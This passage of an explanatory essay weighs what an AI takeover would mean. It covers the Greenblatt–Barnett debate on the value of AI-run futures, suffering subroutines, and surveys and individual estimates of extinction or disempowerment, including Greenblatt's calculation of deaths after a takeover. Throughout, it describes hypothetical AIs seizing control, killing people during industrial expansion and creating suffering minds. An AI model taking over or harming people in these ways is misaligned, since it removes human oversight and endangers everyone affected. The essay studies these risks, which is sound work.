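Greenblatt, who estimated the cost of keeping people alive, thinks Barnett's argument mostly misses the point. In a comment on the essay, he says he expects the vast majority of moral value to come from somebody trying to create it. Only a tiny fraction of the available computing power would go into running the economy, and only some of that computation would be conscious. Minds designed to have excellent lives could also contain far more value per unit of computing power than minds designed to run a factory.

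An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one unit of computing power produces 1 unit of well-being as a side effect when used for ordinary purposes, and 1,000 when used in ways designed to create good lives. Each future has 100 units of computing power.

| Who controls the future | Computing spent on good lives | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, most of them uninterested | 1 | 1,099 |
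| An AI that doesn't want such lives | 0 | 100 |
| An AI that does | 10 | 10,090 |
| An AI that wants them but has a poor idea of what makes them good | 10 | 190 |

Only 1% of the computing in the human future goes to creating good lives, but that future still contains eleven times as much well-being as the future of the AI that doesn't want good lives. Greenblatt thinks the share could be much larger than 1%. Most people might compete for status by owning the finest land on Earth or the prettiest stars, which takes little computing. People who cared about creating good lives could then buy computing power cheaply.

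But the table can also support Barnett's conclusion. If there were a 20% chance that an unaligned AI wanted to create good lives, the average would be 2,098, nearly twice the human total. That result depends on how good the AI's idea of a good life is. Greenblatt thinks that even if two agents both wanted to create good experiences, what one created could easily be worth a hundred times less, by the other's standards, than what the other would have created. The last row applies this reduction, which lowers the average to 118.

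Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly, so an AI that gave itself intense pleasure would also be designing a good experience, even if it didn't care about anyone else's. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents create far fewer beings unless they also want to multiply, and that current training methods seem more likely to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

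I think Greenblatt is right about a wholly indifferent AI whose goal is titanium cubes. Any happiness in its future would be a by-product, which it would remove whenever doing so produced a few more cubes. Barnett's case is stronger for AIs that have learned from people to care about experience, but nobody knows how many AIs will learn this.

Another participant in the exchange gave a general reason to prefer human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans shared out the future equally among their values, yours would get a thousandth. An AI with values picked at random from the million would, on average, give yours a millionth. Barnett asked whether the same worry should apply to our grandchildren, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The participant was somewhat worried about that, but expected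 to have more in common with future humans, who will still feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, than with an unaligned AI.

Human control could also be bad for AIs. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds Emma, a computer emulation based on thousands of human brain scans. To make her safe, the company erases her memory, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and causes her stress or fear whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having it. One stage of this process lasts about ten million years from Emma's point of view but less than two years for the engineers.

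Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which such a process could wrong an AI that is a moral patient, including deception, brainwashing and wrongful destruction. They want developers to delay creating such AIs until they can solve these problems, though they don't think ethical alignment is impossible. Their argument complicates Greenblatt's comparison, because a future under human control might include vast numbers of AI workers with bad lives, though humans could at least care about this and change it.

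### Minds that suffer because it is useful

If an indifferent AI created conscious minds as a by-product, those minds might be unhappy. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss "suffering subroutines", parts or servants of a larger AI that suffer while doing its work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this kind of suffering "incidental" because it is a side effect of pursuing some large-scale goal.

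Pain guides an animal's behaviour, for instance by making it pull away from things that injure it. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain might be the simplest way to do this, since evolution arrived at it. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker robots might build them to feel pain if that was the most efficient way to control them. Humans have empathy partly because our ancestors depended on one another, and an AI with no equals would not have that reason to care how its workers felt.

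Sotala and Gloor give a reason why those workers might not feel pleasure. According to a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, as when fear produces an urge to escape, while positive emotions have looser effects. Joy makes animals play, for example, and play builds skills and friendships that become useful later. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find fixed responses to danger useful but have little use for workers who made friends and developed their own interests, so its workers might feel fear but not joy.

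The AI might also run detailed simulations. To predict how people behave, it could create conscious copies of them, put them in unpleasant situations and then delete them. If it wanted to know how common intelligent life is, it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the pain of wild animals.

A future could be worse than an empty one. An empty universe contains nothing good or bad, so it scores zero on a simple scale where a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable life as −1. Any future with more miserable lives than happy ones scores below zero. The number of suffering minds could also be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. Even if only one in a trillion of them suffered, that would be ten trillion minds, nearly a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived.

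How likely an indifferent AI is to create a great many programs that suffer depends largely on what suffering requires. If quite simple programs can suffer, it probably would. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as some philosophers think, it might create few. It also depends on whether pain is useful to a well-designed machine. Evolution could only modify existing animals, whereas a superintelligence could give a robot a number that measured damage and a rule for keeping it low. People who plan well mostly avoid pain while they pursue their goals, rather than using it to motivate themselves. Someone replying to Barnett suggested that fear and stress might be more useful to an intelligent mind than pain.

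The likelihood of machine consciousness therefore affects the potential for both joy and suffering. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that efficient minds don't need consciousness, the future would probably contain very little of either. If Barnett is right that consciousness arises easily, AI civilisations could have great value, but an AI that didn't care about its workers' feelings could create suffering on an unprecedented scale. Using a high estimate of machine consciousness for the good outcome and a low one for the bad is inconsistent.

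Sotala and Gloor also discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that suffering might not outweigh happiness in the end. Some civilisations might turn part of their resources into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible, and others might do the same for suffering. If a unit of matter could produce equal amounts of either, even a slight bias towards kindness would mean more happiness than suffering overall. This is reassuring about a future with many independent groups, but much less so about a takeover by one indifferent AI, which would have no reason to create the optimised happiness and could prevent anyone else from creating it.

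### How the verdict depends on the moral view

Suppose that in each of four futures we could measure the total happiness and the total suffering. The numbers here are again only illustrations.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in control | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| AI in control, workers mostly content | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI in control, workers mostly suffering | 1 | 5 | −4 |
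| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, an impartial utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally would strongly prefer human control. By comparison, both AI futures have a value close to zero, one positive and the other negative. Barnett would dispute the figures rather than the method, since he thinks an AI civilisation might be worth 1,000 or more.

Someone who counts only suffering, so that happiness never makes up for it, would rank the empty future as the best of the four and the human one as the worst, because it contains the most suffering. If the AI's suffering workers were as numerous as Sotala and Gloor fear, the future with those workers would be the worst instead, though the empty one would still be the best. Sotala and Gloor think an indifferent AI could cause vastly more suffering than an advanced human civilisation, where people would have an interest in helping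 one another.

Human control has its own dangers on this view. Humans slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many from factory farms, and future humans might play computer games with sentient characters who exist only to be hurt. Most people who give priority to suffering don't ignore happiness altogether. Some think it matters more to help people who already exist than to create new happy ones. Others think happiness can outweigh ordinary pain but not torture. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of vast suffering without making extinction more likely, which people with any of these views could support.

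Human-centred views don't depend much on the table. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive will regard their deaths as a catastrophe whether the galaxies fill with contented AIs or with scrap metal. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity itself would count its end as a loss even if everyone now alive died peacefully of old age. Barnett rejects this second view as speciesist, but someone could hold a milder version of it, just as people can want their language to survive without thinking that its speakers matter more than anyone else.

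By Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmopolitan standard, a population of AIs that felt slight satisfaction at each new paperclip would be better than nothing, but it would still lack most of what the two writers hope for.

Even someone who thinks AIs would probably make good successors has a reason to want humans to stay in control for now. Christiano points out that people who have aligned AI can still decide later to create other kinds of minds and give them the stars, but that they couldn't undo a loss of control. In response to a similar argument, Barnett objected that keeping the choice open is valuable only if humans would choose well, and that today's humans will be replaced anyway, by their children if not by AIs. The second point is a fair objection to waiting for generations, because everyone alive today would die in the meantime. It has less force against waiting long enough to learn whether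 the AIs feel anything, and whether what they feel is pleasant.

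## Researchers' estimates of how likely the loss is

People can wait to find out what AIs feel only if they stay in control, and experts disagree enormously about how likely that is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI. Yann LeCun's is below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton's is 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio's is 20%, Eliezer Yudkowsky's is above 95%, and Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9%. Hinton and Bengio pioneered the methods behind today's AI. Some of these people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others also include a permanent loss of power that people survive.

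A single estimate of AI risk can hide disagreement about three separate questions: how likely AIs are to take over, how many people would die if they did, and how much the long-run future would then be worth. Suppose two researchers both put the chance that an AI takeover wipes out humanity at about 10%. The first thinks a takeover is 40% likely and would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. The second thinks a takeover is 11% likely and would have a 90% chance of killing everyone. They agree about the risk of extinction, but the first thinks humanity is more than three times as likely to lose control of the long-run future as the second does.

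### Greenblatt's calculation

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers how many people would die, assuming that a takeover has already happened. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them into an extremely different person without their informed consent, so the altered people that Soares worries about would mostly count as deaths. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover.

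He starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive could be slight caring about people or a reward the AI expects from aliens or other outsiders. A small motive might not be enough if the AI is impatient, in a race or never gets round to acting on it, and he puts the chance of such a failure at 20%. He then lowers this to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large. Multiplying the 85% chance of a motive by the 85% chance that it doesn't fail gives a 72% chance that the AI has a motive to spare people and acts on it.

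That leaves 28%. Some AIs might not want to expand their industry quickly, so Greenblatt ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds two smaller causes of extinction:

- The AI might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left it with an odd preference about humans. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction.
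- The takeover itself might kill everyone, which he considers 5% likely if industrial expansion doesn't. He expects it to kill about a quarter of people on average.

The three figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26% of humanity to the expected deaths. The total is about half of all people, or four billion, averaged over very different outcomes.

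### How much depends on one guess

A commenter on the notes accepts the structure of this argument but puts the probability that the AI would have even a small motive to spare us at no more than 10–15%. Only about 1% of that comes from preferences the AI might get from training, and most of it comes from the possibility that the AI will someday deal with aliens.

Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15% for industrial expansion. But 15% is also the chance he gives of an AI having no motive to spare people, and he thinks an all-powerful AI of that kind would kill everyone. If that is where the number comes from, we can replace it with the commenter's guess and keep the rest of the calculation. The totals below allow for overlap between the causes, so Greenblatt's total is slightly under 25%.

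| | Greenblatt's guess | The commenter's guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI has some motive to spare people | 85% | 10–15% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% | 85–90% |
| Everyone dies, from any cause | 22% | 86–91% |
| Average share of people who die | About half | 91–94% |

No other input has nearly as much effect. Doubling the chances of extinction from active motives and from the takeover itself would raise Greenblatt's total only from 22% to 30%. Even if we instead keep his 15-to-25 ratio of extinction to mass death, extinction is slightly more likely than not under the commenter's guess. So someone can agree with Greenblatt about almost everything and still reach an estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

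The commenter's main reason is that an AI would care about people in the right way only if alignment had gone very well, in which case it wouldn't have taken over. Suppose 60% of the AIs we might build care about people, and 10% of those would take over, as would 50% of the rest. Then only 23% of takeovers would be by AIs that care about people.

This point holds up well for AIs that care a lot about us, but less well for those that care slightly. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to save us has almost as much reason to take over as one that would give up nothing. If both were equally likely to take over, a takeover would be no evidence about which kind we were facing. The commenter could still be right that slight caring of the right kind is rare, but that would have to follow from how training works.

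### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would then have to kill them or lose. Societies also tend to hold out until their hospitals, armies and power grids fail, after which deaths rise very fast. The reader compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just the right force to kill half the passengers.

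This reader gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant living in a zoo, 8% to an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. The reader then says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people. That figure seems to assume that none of the 63% involves a takeover, which leaves a 37% chance of one. If about half of all people die in the 8% case, expected deaths are 33% overall, and 33 divided by 37 is 89%. But some takeovers might kill hardly anyone, and if those made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the figure would fall to 70%.

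Greenblatt's numbers are closer to this than they look. His average death rate of 35% in the cases without extinction could combine takeovers that kill almost nobody with others that kill almost everybody.

Barnett, who expects AIs to negotiate with us, told a critic that he sees around a 5% chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction, if AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. His estimate isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's calculation and thinks a takeover is 20% likely would also arrive at 5%.

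Yudkowsky and Soares start from a different assumption, that someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They are nearly certain that everyone would then die. Their estimate covers both the AI takeover and the deaths that follow, so they would have to be nearly certain of each.

Several researchers at AI companies gave figures in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*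 that Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This warning is about AI takeover, which could happen even if everyone survived.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, an outsider to the subject, had worried more about climate change than about AI. Until recently, his main objection to worrying about AI was that it would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, October 2026), he writes that people who have thought about the subject answered objections like his long ago. He had just read Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a day and found it better than he expected, but he says he is "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anybody of a particular position. He also mentions that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years isn't considered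 extreme.

### What the surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of the roughly 20,000 contacted. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean raised by a minority who gave much higher figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

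The question covers both everyone dying and a peaceful but permanent takeover, so a researcher who expects AIs to keep us in comfortable captivity could give the same answer as one who expects them to kill us all.

Some critics think the survey exaggerates the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. People who already worry about AI may also have been more willing to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. That is a good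 defence against bias, but it also means that some answers come from people who had barely considered the subject.

The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since wording can shift a forecast by 69 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction probably doesn't mean much. The survey is also three years old, and AI changes quickly.

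The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much more recent. It questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which over 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. The median expert gave these probabilities:

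| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This question is only about deaths. It covers a disaster that killed a billion people and left humans in charge, but not a takeover that killed nobody. So the panel's 10% and the 5% from 2023 are estimates for different events, and neither is an estimate of the chance that AIs take over.

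A survey by a team at University College London seems to contradict both. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answer appears to be no. The team surveyed over 4,000 researchers, with a response rate of 4%, and asked them in an open question what one thing worried them most. The two surveys could both be accurate, because someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

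The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a higher average, 50.5%, on a version of the 2023 question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that much of the public is worried too. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could want that at almost any level of risk, so we can infer little about the probabilities they would give.

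### The question nobody asks

None of these surveys has a question about what the future would be worth after a takeover. The 2023 survey has one about the long-run effects of AI that can do everything people can, with answers from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. However, the question is about the effect on humanity, and its example of an extremely bad outcome is human extinction, so respondents who thought our AI successors would live wonderful lives had no way to say so.

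An older and much smaller survey of people who work on AI risk came closer by asking how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been, for reasons connected with AI safety. The median answers to the question's two versions were 20% and 30%. But these answers still don't separate the chance of a takeover from the value of what comes after it. A person who answered 20% might think takeovers are 20% likely and always ruinous, or 40% likely and ruinous half the time.

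The remaining estimates are a few individual guesses, such as Christiano's in 2018 that unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. There is therefore no expert consensus for or against the claim that almost nothing of worth would survive a takeover.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can check estimates of the chance of an AI takeover against past results, the way weather forecasters can count how often it rained on days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates at all. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts probably aren't very reliable, but replies that every policy on AI depends on some guess about the future, and that it's better to know what the guesses are. The estimates also show that some people who work in AI are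 worried about extinction, contrary to a once-common claim.

Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. The experts expect losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Accuracy on such questions would be a reason to take the panel more seriously, though predicting cybercrime losses is very different from predicting what a superintelligence would do with us.

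Agreement among many people is weak evidence if they have all read the same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave an estimate of 10% when asked the 2023 question. Those models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are far from independent. Human experts think more independently, but many of them have also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, or one another.

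A rough estimate can still be enough for some decisions. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%. Greenblatt similarly thinks that whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely shouldn't much change what people do, since a takeover would be terrible either way. That seems right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but less so for someone deciding whether to accept a small risk of one in return for faster cures, because the number of people likely to die would be a large part of the harm to weigh against the cures.
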